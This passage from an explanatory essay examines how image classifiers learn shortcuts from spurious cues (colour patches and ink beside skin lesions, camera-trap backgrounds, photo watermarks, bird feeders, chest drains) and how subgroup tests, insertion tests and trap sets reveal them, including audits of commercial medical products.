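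| Benign, never had a patch | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Malignant, as photographed | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 0.191 | 0.512 |

The original network made almost no mistakes on benign images that contained patches. Replacing the patches with artificial skin raised the predicted probability of cancer for 99.7% of these images, by an average of 27 percentage points, and the network then classified 21% of them as malignant. The artificial skin itself does not explain the increase, because painting it over random areas of images without patches moved predictions slightly towards benign.

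Even with the patches removed, the network still did much better on these images than on benign images that had never had a patch (0.788 against 0.537). Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to appear beside lesions that are more obviously benign. The patched images might also share some other cue, such as a camera. Either way, comparing images with and without patches would have exaggerated the effect of the patches, because the gap between the two groups was 46 percentage points and removing the patches closed only 21 of them.

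The insertion test gave a more worrying result. Before the team added patches, the network correctly identified 88.6% of the 361 malignant lesions, or about 320. Afterwards it identified 19.1%, or about 69, so it missed about 78% of the cancers it had found before. The paper gives this loss as 69.5%, but that figure is the difference between the two sensitivities, which is a share of all 361 malignant images.

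A pasted patch could also lower the score by hiding something useful. To check this, the team filled the same areas with artificial skin instead. The predictions hardly changed, so the patches themselves had lowered the score.

### Why the archive could not show the danger

A developer who suspected the patches could have labelled them and compared the network's specificity on benign images with and without a patch. It would have been 0.999 with a patch and 0.537 without one. The gap might have raised suspicions, but it would have looked like a problem with false alarms on the images without patches, because the network would have appeared close to perfect on the images with them.

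The dangerous mistake is to call a cancer benign because there is a patch beside it, but there were no photographs of cancers with patches on which to measure this. Nauta and colleagues therefore report the sensitivity for patched images as "n.a." The AUC within the patched group is undefined, as it was for the COVID-19 sources that supplied only one label. The AUC within the unpatched group can be calculated, but a network following the mixed rule judges those images by the lesion, so a good score would not show what happens when a patch appears.

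A bigger test set from the same images would not have helped, because Nauta and colleagues counted patches in every image they had downloaded. An error audit would also have failed, because none of the missed cancers would have had a patch.

The original and retrained networks also scored similarly on the full test set. The original found 90.2% of cancers and correctly cleared 75.0% of benign lesions, while the retrained network found 86.8% and cleared 77.5%. A developer comparing these scores might well have preferred the original, even though it missed four out of five cancers in images that contained a patch.

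The harm this could do depends on whether patches appear beside cancers in practice. A clinic that never used colour charts would not have the problem, but it would come up constantly in a clinic that put a chart in every photograph, perhaps to get more accurate colours.

### A partial repair

Retraining on images without patches solved most of the problem for benign lesions, which the network then classified almost equally well with or without a patch (0.999 and 0.993). But inserting patches beside malignant lesions still lowered its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. It missed about 39% of the cancers it had found before, half the share that the original network missed.

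This is odd, because the retrained network's training images should have contained no patches from which it could learn to associate patches with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches are so unlike anything in the training data that the network's predictions become unreliable. Another possibility is that some coloured edges remained in the benign training images. The team used patch outlines from Rieger and colleagues, which did not always cover the whole patch. The team enlarged the outlines, but some edges may still have fallen outside them.

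If the patches are simply strange to the network, the insertion test overstates the shortcut in the original network, because some of the fall in sensitivity from 0.886 to 0.191 would come from the strangeness of a pasted oval rather than from what the network had learned about patches. Sensitivity fell by 70 percentage points in the original network and 33 in the retrained one, so the learned association might account for about half of the original fall. This estimate is crude, because the original network had trained on thousands of patches, so they were not strange to it. Real photographs of cancers with patches would give a better answer.

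Rieger and colleagues had instead left the patches in the images and added a training penalty for using them. According to Nauta and colleagues, this slightly improved performance on the archive's own test images, whereas removing the patches made no meaningful difference. Neither result measures the danger to patients with cancer, because those test images include no cancers with patches.

Collecting the missing photographs would be the most direct solution. A clinic could place a colour chart beside lesions before anyone knew the diagnosis, so that benign and malignant lesions had charts equally often. This would provide real images of malignant lesions with charts, and a developer could measure the classifier's sensitivity on them directly.

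### Generated images are not a reliable source of counterexamples

Developers sometimes add artificial images to a collection that has too few real ones of some kind. Mikołajczyk and colleagues examined whether this makes shortcuts worse. They trained image generators on the ISIC images, some on both diagnoses together and some on one diagnosis at a time, and labelled artifacts in 4,000 of the generated images.

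The generators strengthened the strongest correlation, between frames and malignancy. Frames appeared in 25% of the real malignant images and in 37% to 38% of the generated ones. Large black frames and strongly darkened edges never appeared in the generated benign images, where the few frames were barely visible. Among the generated images, pen marks appeared only in benign ones. The generators had therefore removed some kinds of counterexample. The correlation for rulers reversed. The generator trained on both diagnoses put a ruler in 186 of 1,000 benign images and 110 of 1,000 malignant ones.

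Classifiers trained only on generated images were also easier to mislead. An inserted frame switched 290 or 413 predictions on average, depending on the type of generator, compared with 129 for a classifier trained on real images. The team also trained classifiers on the real images plus 15,000 generated malignant ones. When the generator had been trained only on malignant images, frames switched 59 predictions and rulers still switched 81. With the other type of generator, frames switched 223. Anyone using a generator to supply counterexamples therefore has to check that its images are counterexamples.

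### Trap sets

When both conflict cells contain images, a developer can expose a shortcut by rearranging the data, without altering any image. Bissoto and colleagues call the result a trap set. They choose training images so that artifacts correlate more strongly with the diagnosis than in the original collection, and test images so that the correlations are reversed.

The counts for rulers can illustrate this. From the 2,000 images that Mikołajczyk and colleagues labelled, a developer could make the following split.

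| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 200 | 0 |
| Benign, no ruler | 200 | 0 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 0 | 200 |
| Benign, ruler | 0 | 200 |

A network that learned "ruler means malignant" would make no errors in training and get every test image wrong. One that judged only by the lesion would do about equally well on both sets. For simplicity, this example uses a single artifact that correlates perfectly with the label, whereas Bissoto and colleagues strengthened the correlations for seven artifacts. Dhont and colleagues used the same logic when they reversed the label associated with a hospital source between training and testing.

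Bissoto and colleagues tested two network designs this way. Both did very well on the training and validation images, but on the trap test one had an AUC of 0.53 and the other 0.45. A score of 0.53 is little better than guessing. The 0.45 is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because that network ranked benign lesions above malignant ones slightly more often than not, which would happen if it followed artifacts whose link to the diagnosis had been reversed.

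The networks had also learned something about lesions, since their AUCs were 0.79 and 0.72 on the dermoscopic images of the Atlas, which had not been rearranged. In the trap test, the reversed artifacts evidently cancelled out the information the networks got from the lesion.

A trap set measures how a network behaves when artifacts are much more useful in its training data than they normally are. The natural correlations in the original ISIC images are modest, so artifacts would help a network trained on those images less. The near-chance scores therefore do not show how much such a network would rely on artifacts, or how well ordinary skin classifiers work.

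Trap sets are better suited to comparing remedies. Replacing the background with an average image raised the two AUCs only to 0.56 and 0.62. Some artifacts, such as hair, gel bubbles and rulers, lie on top of the lesion, so replacing the background does not remove them.

The team also tried adding seven small classifiers, one per artifact, and training the main network to give them as little information as possible. This raised the AUC of the design that had scored 0.45 to 0.51 on the trap test, and from 0.72 to 0.76 on the Atlas. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that using all seven at once could have hidden the benefit of some of them. When they targeted rulers alone in their own altered data, the best of three similar methods raised the AUC on images with rulers from 0.831 to 0.958. All of these methods require someone to label the artifact in the training images.

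A developer could not build a full trap set for coloured patches from the ISIC archive. It would be easy to assemble a training set with a stronger correlation between patches and benign lesions, but the archive lacks the malignant lesions with patches that the test set would need.

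## Backgrounds in animal photographs: a staged demonstration and natural collections

The best-known example of a classifier relying on backgrounds in animal photographs comes from deliberately arranged data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there was not. The researchers had hand-picked its 20 training photographs so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was.

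Both conflict cells were therefore empty by design. The three researchers wanted to test whether people would notice a classifier's flaw, and they write, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". Nobody used the classifier for anything other than this demonstration.

The classifier was also poorly suited to recognising animals because its input came from an early layer of a network Google had already trained, and early layers mostly represent simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

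### What the students noticed

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow, so the students saw one counterexample of each kind. They said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with marks showing which parts had most influenced each answer, and answered the same questions again.

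| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The first column amounts to a very small error audit. Both errors suggested that the classifier relied on snow, and fewer than half of these fairly expert students mentioned it. The explanations probably helped a lot, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without them, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

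*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) omits some of this context when it lists the husky classifier among predictors that do well on their own test sets but would fail in the real world. That description fits a shortcut found in an ordinary collection, but the husky demonstration was staged. It shows that a classifier can learn to rely on snow when nothing in 20 photographs contradicts that shortcut. It does not show how often natural collections lack such counterexamples.

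### Cameras that never move

Camera traps can link an animal to a background without anyone staging the photographs. Biologists fix a camera in one place, and it takes pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background hardly changes, so if most of the animals at one camera are coyotes, the rocks and bushes in front of it become a cue for coyotes.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied 57,868 images, each labelled with one of 15 kinds of animal or as empty, from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained networks on images taken on even days at ten of the locations and tested them on images taken on odd days at the same locations. They also tested the networks on images from nine of the other ten locations, whose backgrounds were not in the training images. The table shows the share of test images that the networks labelled wrongly.

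| Images used | Locations seen in training | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images, including empty ones | 20.8% | 41.1% |
| Whole images, animals only | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Images cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate roughly doubled at new locations in every row. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in the mix probably does not explain the increase.

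### Counterexamples in the camera-trap images

The shortcut is to predict whichever animal is common at that camera. Photographs of other animals from the same camera are counterexamples, and so are photographs of coyotes from cameras where coyotes are uncommon.

Beery and colleagues chart the species at each location but do not give a table of counts. They say every location has a few common species and a long tail of rarer ones, in proportions that differ from place to place. This is enough to establish that species appeared at several training locations. If each of the ten training cameras recorded at least three of the 15 kinds of animal, each kind appeared at two or more cameras on average, and the long tail suggests that cameras recorded more than three kinds. Their sample pictures also show both bobcats and coyotes at each of three cameras.

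*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) lists 32 cameras that each recorded between 7 and 17 classes. So the background seldom determines the species, although some rarer species may never have appeared at some cameras.

Many of the pictures are dark or blurred, or show only part of an animal, so the location can still help a network, as the hospital did in the pneumonia study. Training on more images from the same cameras made little difference. In a test with cropped images, Beery and colleagues trained networks on a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. The small rise may be partly noise, since the main experiment also used all the images and reached only 80.4%.

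The empty frames are another kind of counterexample, because they show the background without any animal. Including them in training made little difference (first two rows of the table), although the comparison is slightly uneven because the first row also counts empty frames in the test. Little benefit is expected, because an empty frame contradicts the rule "this background means there is a coyote" but gives no information about which animal is likely when there is one.

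The published data give a location number for every image, so nobody would have had to label the cue by hand, as researchers did for chest drains and rulers. A developer could count each species at each camera in minutes, then measure accuracy separately on images of species that are rare at that camera but common at others. This test would need no new locations.

### How much of the gap is due to backgrounds

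*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on identifying British wildlife, attributes the higher error rate at new locations largely to networks exploiting the fixed backgrounds. That is plausible, but the error rates alone do not establish it. Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the gap between new and familiar locations from 22 percentage points to 11. However, it also made the animals larger in the network's input, which helped at familiar locations too. Relative to the error rate at familiar locations, the error rate at new locations rose from 2.2 times as high to 2.4 times.

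Locations also differ in other ways, such as the camera model, flash and angle. The test images from familiar locations were taken a day or so apart from training images, so some may show the same individual animal in the same weather. An insertion test could separate these effects, and the empty frames would make it easy to run. A tester could paste a coyote from one camera into an empty frame from another and check whether the classifier's label changed.

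The ability to find an animal carried over to new locations better than the ability to identify it. Beery and colleagues also trained networks to draw a box around each animal. Their average precision, where 100% is perfect, was about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. When the team took the most confident result from each burst of pictures, average precision was about 85% at both.

Current systems first use a general detector called MegaDetector to find the animals and discard empty frames. A second model, often trained for one region, then identifies the species from the crop. According to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), classifying crops is more accurate than classifying whole images, though new locations remain a persistent difficulty. *WildIng* (2026) examines a larger change in location, between the African savanna and the American Southwest.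 Its African images are crops that each contain a single animal, so they include no empty frames, but they also contain much less background for a network to learn.

Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten training locations, though going from two to ten had made little difference. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) later described 292,732 images from 143 locations in the same region, again including the empty frames.

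Unlike the husky classifier, some camera-trap systems are in use. TrailGuard AI, for example, detects tigers and people on a processor inside the camera and sends an alert about 30 seconds after the camera is triggered. *Standing on Open Shoulders* also cites an evaluation of camera-trap platforms on their users' own pictures, which found that the platforms generally recognised a low to moderate share of each species and that most users would still have to check the results. The evaluation shows why users should test a system on pictures from their own cameras, but neither example shows that a deployed system relies on backgrounds.

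### The photographer's tag on horse pictures

PASCAL VOC is a collection of Flickr photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The 2007 version has 9,963 images with 20 kinds of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), Bach, Montavon and colleagues used it to compare a neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small local patterns in different parts of an image and feeds the summary to a simple classifier.

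The neural network and the Fisher vector classifier did almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%, but heatmaps showed that they recognized them in different ways. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small copyright tag gave the source of the photograph.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) confirmed the shortcut on individual images in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. It also changed its answer to "horse" after they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

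About a fifth of the horse images had the tag in both the training and test sets. The untagged horse images are counterexamples, but as with the coloured patches in the skin images, the counterexamples that matter most are of the other kind, here pictures with a tag but no horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the tags appear "distinctively on horse images", but give no count for the other 19 classes. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says only that the horse images had a watermark especially often. There may be no tagged images without horses, or just a few. Someone could settle this by looking through all 9,963 images, which would take less than six hours at two seconds each.

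The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade. The test images had it as often as the training images, and anyone auditing the classifier's errors would have looked at the wrong images, since the classifier did well on tagged horses.

Training on the horse pictures without a tag may not have led the classifier to recognise the animal itself either. Many of them came from show-jumping events, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used hurdles. They grouped the heatmaps for horse images by similarity and found four patterns: the horse and rider, hurdles and similar objects, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. The same classifier identified boats mainly by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane.

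The researchers had accidentally given the neural network a shortcut too. They had made its training images square by repeating the pixels at the edges, and in pictures of aeroplanes this usually added a band of plain blue sky. The network learned to use the band as evidence of an aeroplane, and its output changed strongly when the researchers filled in the edges differently. They had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and discovered it only by grouping the heatmaps.

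The reason the network did not rely on the tag is less clear. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses. But they had also adapted the network to the 2012 version of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 version, so the two were not trained on the same set of horse pictures.

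A later paper, *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), found the tag shortcut in another kind of model. The experiment treated PASCAL VOC's horse images as anomalies and ImageNet images as normal, and the model's heatmaps highlighted tags, bars and fences. Because all the horse images came from one collection and all the normal images from another, much like in the COVID-19 datasets, the result is weaker evidence about what a model would learn from PASCAL VOC alone.

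### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

ImageNet itself has many cues of this kind. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes of its standard version. For each class, they used a network's internal representation of the training images to find the main ways those images differed. A person then spent about 13 hours reviewing the ten most suspicious patterns for each class, with example photographs and heatmaps, and marking those that showed something other than the labelled object. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues remained, in 233 classes.

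The clearest count is for hummingbirds, where a bird feeder is visible in 15% of the training images and part of one in another 15%. Feeders appear in no other class, so the training set has no examples of a feeder without a hummingbird, although at least 70% of the hummingbird images have no feeder.

Neuhaus and colleagues found the missing counterexamples outside ImageNet by searching other public photographs for feeders without hummingbirds. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled the pictures the researchers selected "hummingbird". Some of these pictures showed bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The classifiers also mistook graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. ImageNet's test images could not have revealed these errors.

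Water jets, by contrast, appear in the training images of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. Classifiers mislabelled many fountains as fireboats. An ordinary test can reveal such mistakes, so checking the fountain class for errors would have had a fair chance of exposing this shortcut.

The team then assembled Spurious ImageNet, a test set with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Each photograph shows the cue without the object. For each class, they used AUC to measure how well a classifier distinguished examples of the object from these photographs. A classifier that ignored the cue should score close to 1.0.

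This test gives some evidence of what happens when training includes the missing images. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the collection, has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so its pictures of feeders are labeled "feeder". The average AUC of one network design, ViT-B, was 0.850 after training on the standard version, 0.931 after training on the larger one, and 0.917 after training on the larger one and then the standard one. The counterexamples may not account for all of the improvement, since ImageNet-21k also adds a great deal of other data.

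How the team chose the photographs also affects the scores. They kept a picture only if at least two of four classifiers, all trained on the standard version, mistook it for the object, so those four look worse than they would on a random sample of feeders. ViT-B was not one of the four, which makes the comparison above fairer, though it was trained on the same images.

Classifiers first trained on web images did not do better than those first trained on ImageNet-21k. Those first trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, scored between 0.858 and 0.912. Most were then trained further on ImageNet, which may have brought some of the shortcuts back. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports a similar effect. When a web-trained model was kept fixed and given a new final layer trained on ImageNet, it lost much of its advantage on images where the usual cues were weak. The study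 also found that the 89 models it compared tended to have trouble with the same classes, which suggests that the training images matter more than network design.

### Polar bears on grass

Like the X-ray models trained on images and reports, CLIP models learn from images paired with text, in this case captioned pictures from the web. *From What to How* (2025) tested several CLIP models on a set of cues that included 50 from Spurious ImageNet. The CLIP models relied on the cues less than ImageNet-trained linear classifiers did, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones.

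But cues from ImageNet may be the wrong ones to test, because web images could have correlations of their own. To look for them, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set called CounterAnimal, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected recent photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they picked the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst. The test set has 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

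That model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of the vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. Other models also did worse on the hard photographs. The table shows some of the published accuracies as error rates.

| Model | Training images | Errors, easy | Errors, hard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 32.9% | 63.1% | 1.9 |
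| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 19.1% | 36.7% | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 17.8% | 33.7% | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 10.7% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 15.0% | 25.0% | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 10.9% | 18.5% | 1.7 |

Because accuracy drops less with larger models and better-filtered data, Wang and colleagues conclude that both reduce reliance on backgrounds. They also report that this holds after adjusting for overall accuracy. The error ratios suggest a more cautious reading, because the better CLIP models make fewer mistakes on both groups but still make nearly twice as many on the hard photographs as on the others.

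They also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. The ImageNet models' ratios are only slightly lower, and the difference could come from how the photographs were selected, since a CLIP model's mistakes determined which ones counted as hard.

The hard photographs may be hard for other reasons too. A vulture in a tree has folded wings and may be partly hidden by branches, while one in the sky has its wings spread against a plain background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause of the gaps. One way to avoid the problem is to vary the background independently of the object, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) does by using the same set of generated backgrounds for all 33 of its classes.

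### How rare the backgrounds are in web collections

LAION could contain no pictures of polar bears on grass, or thousands of them. Wang and colleagues describe the hard backgrounds as less common, but they infer this from the models' performance and give no count of such images in LAION. In their own photographs, which come from iNaturalist, 45% are in the hard groups, which is a reason to doubt the claim. Such backgrounds are evidently not rare on iNaturalist, though captioned pictures from the rest of the web may favour more typical scenes.

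Collecting more web images does not seem to solve the problem. LAION-2B is about five times the size of LAION-400M and, if the mix of backgrounds is similar, has about five times as many counterexamples, yet the ratio of errors in the table is unchanged. The gap also persisted in networks trained on chest X-rays from Stanford as the number of images without drains grew.

Lacking these counts, researchers have built collections with known proportions. Wang and colleagues made one with nine kinds of object, in which 80% of the training images of each kind had the same background colour and the other 20% had various colours. They trained CLIP models further on these images and found that learning from captions gave no real advantage over ordinary training on labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

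*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's photographs to build a more extreme case, similar to the husky experiment. For a pair of similar birds, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, every training photograph of one bird has the same kind of background, and every photograph of the other has a different kind. The test set includes photographs with these backgrounds swapped. The photographs are natural and unedited, but the researchers created the complete correlation between bird and background by choosing which ones to use.

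A direct count for LAION would take fairly little work. Someone could randomly sample 1,000 pictures whose captions mention polar bears, remove those that do not show one, and label the backgrounds of the rest. If about 5% showed grass, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. OpenAI has not published the training data for its own CLIP models, so outsiders cannot make the same count for them.

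## Products on sale whose training images are closed

Companies that sell medical classifiers seldom publish their training images, so outsiders usually cannot count the counterexamples in them. Outsiders can still run subgroup tests and insertion tests by giving a product images and recording its outputs. The products below had a regulator's permission or were already on sale in some countries. Researchers tested them on collected images outside routine care, so the errors they found did not affect any patient's treatment.

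### Ink and scale bars beside a mole

Moleanalyzer-pro, from the German company FotoFinder, scores dermoscopic images of moles for melanoma. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it, so the ink may appear in photographs. In a 2019 paper in JAMA Dermatology, Julia Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg examined how ink affected the program, using three sets of images of 130 lesions: without ink, with ink, and cropped to exclude the ink.

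| Images | Harmless moles correctly cleared | Melanomas found |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 22 of 23 |
| With ink | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 23 of 23 |
| Cropped | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 23 of 23 |

Ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and caused 41 more false alarms, the likely harm being unnecessary surgery. The coloured patches in the ISIC archive had the opposite effect on a research model, making it miss cancers. Cropped images gave better results than images without ink, so something else around the moles may also have been raising their scores, or the program may do better when the lesion fills more of the picture.

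FotoFinder had trained the program on more than 120,000 images. The Heidelberg team suggested that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images than in the benign ones, and that the program had learned the association. They based this hypothesis on the program's behaviour, which does not show how many benign training images had ink.

The team later tested the product with scale bars, the printed rulers that show a lesion's size. For *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021), they digitally added six manufacturers' bars to images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. FotoFinder had by then trained the program on more than 150,000 images. Without a bar, the program correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as harmless. Four of the six bars lowered that figure to between 43.9% and 0%, the latter meaning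 that the program called every harmless mole a melanoma. None of the bars significantly changed the share of melanomas it found.

Only two scale bars significantly lowered the AUC, from 0.953 to 0.848 with one and 0.520 with the other. So at least two of the four bars that caused false alarms did so without significantly changing how well the program ranked the lesions. This can happen when a bar raises every score by a similar amount, as with the hospital shortcut in pneumonia detection. A clinic that always used the same bar could correct for this with a higher threshold, but no threshold would help much at an AUC of 0.520, which is close to guessing. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for such programs unless the developer has taken specific measures against the effect.

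### A chest X-ray product whose maker labelled drains

Annalise, a Sydney company, sells a program that looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays, including pneumothorax. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested whether the program relied on chest drains, as the research model did. Annalise funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for or were seconded to the company. Luke Oakden-Rayner, who had labelled the drains in the original audit, was also an author and had no interests to declare.

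Drains were among the 124 findings, so the program had learned to report a drain separately from a pneumothorax. The test used 2,557 X-ray studies from Australian clinics and from MIMIC-CXR, the public Boston collection. Three chest radiologists labelled each study. The team distinguished simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and nearby structures to one side.

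| | AUC, all studies | AUC, studies without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pneumothorax | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Tension pneumothorax | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The team had decided in advance that a fall of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and there was no fall. This is good evidence that the product does not share the weakness of the research model, which had an AUC of 0.77 on undrained cases.

The paper gives no AUC for images with a drain, although the test set had 280 studies with one. Of the 166 studies with a simple pneumothorax, 101 had a drain, as did ten of the 49 with a tension pneumothorax, so at least 169 studies with a drain showed no pneumothorax. These are counterexamples to the rule "drain means pneumothorax", and leaving out every image with a drain removes them from the test.

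The overall AUC does not reveal much about them either. Only about 3% of the pairs it averages over compare an image of an undrained simple pneumothorax with an image that shows a drain but no pneumothorax. The program could have ranked those pairs barely better than chance and still scored 0.981 overall if it ranked nearly all the other pairs involving a drain correctly. This worst case probably did not happen, but the published AUCs do not rule it out.

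Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels for the similar results across subgroups. They note that the AUC for simple pneumothorax fell most, to 0.968, in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup in the study without its own training label. They call this evidence circumstantial, and the drop may also have occurred because pneumothoraces are harder to see when a patient is lying down. A separate label for drains may not prevent the shortcut, because a network can detect and report a drain and still use it as evidence of a pneumothorax.

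### False alarms on images with a drain

Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues (2022) report the missing half of the subgroup test in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax*. They ran a later version of the program, designed to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, on 985 cases from four hospitals in the Mass General Brigham network in the United States. Annalise also funded this study, and three of the authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it.

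| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with pneumothorax | 144 | 291 |
| Cases without pneumothorax | 47 | 503 |
| AUC | 0.931 | 0.982 |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Specificity | 46.8% | 96.2% |

The program raised a false alarm in more than half of the patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. These patients made up fewer than one in ten of the negatives but accounted for 25 of the 44 false alarms. Of the program's 25 misses, 23 were in patients without a drain. Both patterns are consistent with a drain shortcut, but sensitivity was still 92.1% in patients without a drain, so the program was mostly detecting the pneumothorax itself.

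Seah and colleagues' check would not have raised any concern about these cases. The AUC was 0.982 for cases without a drain and 0.979 for all cases. Even the drained group's AUC of 0.931 suggests a milder problem than the specificity of 46.8% does, perhaps for the same reason as with some of the scale bars.

The false alarms may have other causes. Air under the skin and air around the heart often accompany a pneumothorax, and the program's specificity was below 50% for patients with either of them. These may be largely the same patients as those with drains, and the study reports each finding separately, so it is unclear which cue mattered most. Tubes in general do not seem to be the problem, since specificity was 88.5% among 174 negatives with other lines, tubes or devices, such as pacemakers.

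Some of the 25 false alarms could also have been correct. The radiologists who set the reference labels saw only the X-ray, whereas the hospital's original readers might also have had the patient's history and CT scans. The team selected 500 cases with a pneumothorax in the original report but counted only 435 positives in the final analysis. Exclusions account for at most 15 of the missing 65, so the radiologists must have overruled at least 50 of the original reports. If many of those patients had a drain and a little remaining air, the program may have detected air that the radiologists did not. An insertion test would help settle this.

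The program also had to identify tension pneumothorax, and drains caused no extra false alarms on this task. Specificity was 97.1% with a drain and 94.9% without. Only 16% of the tension cases had a drain, compared with 40% of the other pneumothoraces, so a drain was not a sign of tension in these hospitals. If the training data had the same pattern, a program that used drains as a cue would produce roughly these results.

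The maker's closest thing to a reply is the discussion its employees wrote with the hospital's researchers. Hillis and colleagues accept that the model may use drains and the two kinds of misplaced air to identify a pneumothorax. They also suggest that it may be flagging pneumothoraces that have since resolved. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* quotes their point that a human reader might use the same findings, gaining sensitivity but losing some specificity.

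That defence is fair for a tool that leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist, but less convincing for one that decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first. Of the 454 cases the program flagged, about 167 already had a drain. Moving those patients up the queue could delay the reading of an X-ray from someone with an unnoticed collapsed lung.

### From a product's answers to its training images

A large effect from a cue is evidence that a product relies on it, but very different training sets could produce the same effect. In the simplest case, the training set had no images in one conflict cell, for example no benign images with ink.

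The effect can be just as large when the training set has many counterexamples. In the Mass General Brigham cases, 33% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 8.5% of the others did, a ratio of 3.9. If a maker trained on 100,000 negatives with the same proportions, about 8,500 of them would have a drain. The cue would still be informative, as with the two hospitals in the pneumonia study, and a network that used it optimally would multiply the odds of pneumothorax by 3.9 whenever it detected a drain. If a faint line in an image suggested a 20% chance of pneumothorax, detecting a drain would raise that to 49%, which could easily cross the threshold for an alarm. The false alarms on drained images therefore do not show that the maker's training data lacked counterexamples.

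The cue that misleads a classifier may be missing from its training images. Nauta and colleagues retrained a network on images without patches, but pasted patches still misled it, perhaps because they were unfamiliar. A scale bar of an unfamiliar design could affect Moleanalyzer-pro in the same way. Testers can check by inserting a meaningless mark of the same size and contrast. If the mark has the same effect as the scale bar, unfamiliarity is the better explanation. If it doesn't, the program has probably learned an association with scale bars, but the number of benign training images with a bar remains unknown.

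Readers can't reliably infer the makeup of the training data from an even result either. Nam and colleagues' colour classifier did well on balanced images despite its lopsided training data, because colour was easy to learn. Similarly, a program might detect pneumothorax equally well with and without drains because its labels were accurate or its training set was enormous, even if most of the positives had drains. Seah and colleagues mention their program's high overall performance as another possible reason for its even results.

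Their test set, which they say came from the same population as the training data, provides more direct evidence. It contained both kinds of counterexample: 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain and at least 169 studies with a drain but no pneumothorax. Annalise's training set was hundreds of times larger, so it almost certainly contained both kinds too. Their proportions in the training set are much less certain, because the team selected the test cases to cover a wide variety of disease. No comparable evidence exists for Moleanalyzer-pro, because the Heidelberg researchers assembled the test images themselves and controlled which ones had ink or a scale bar.

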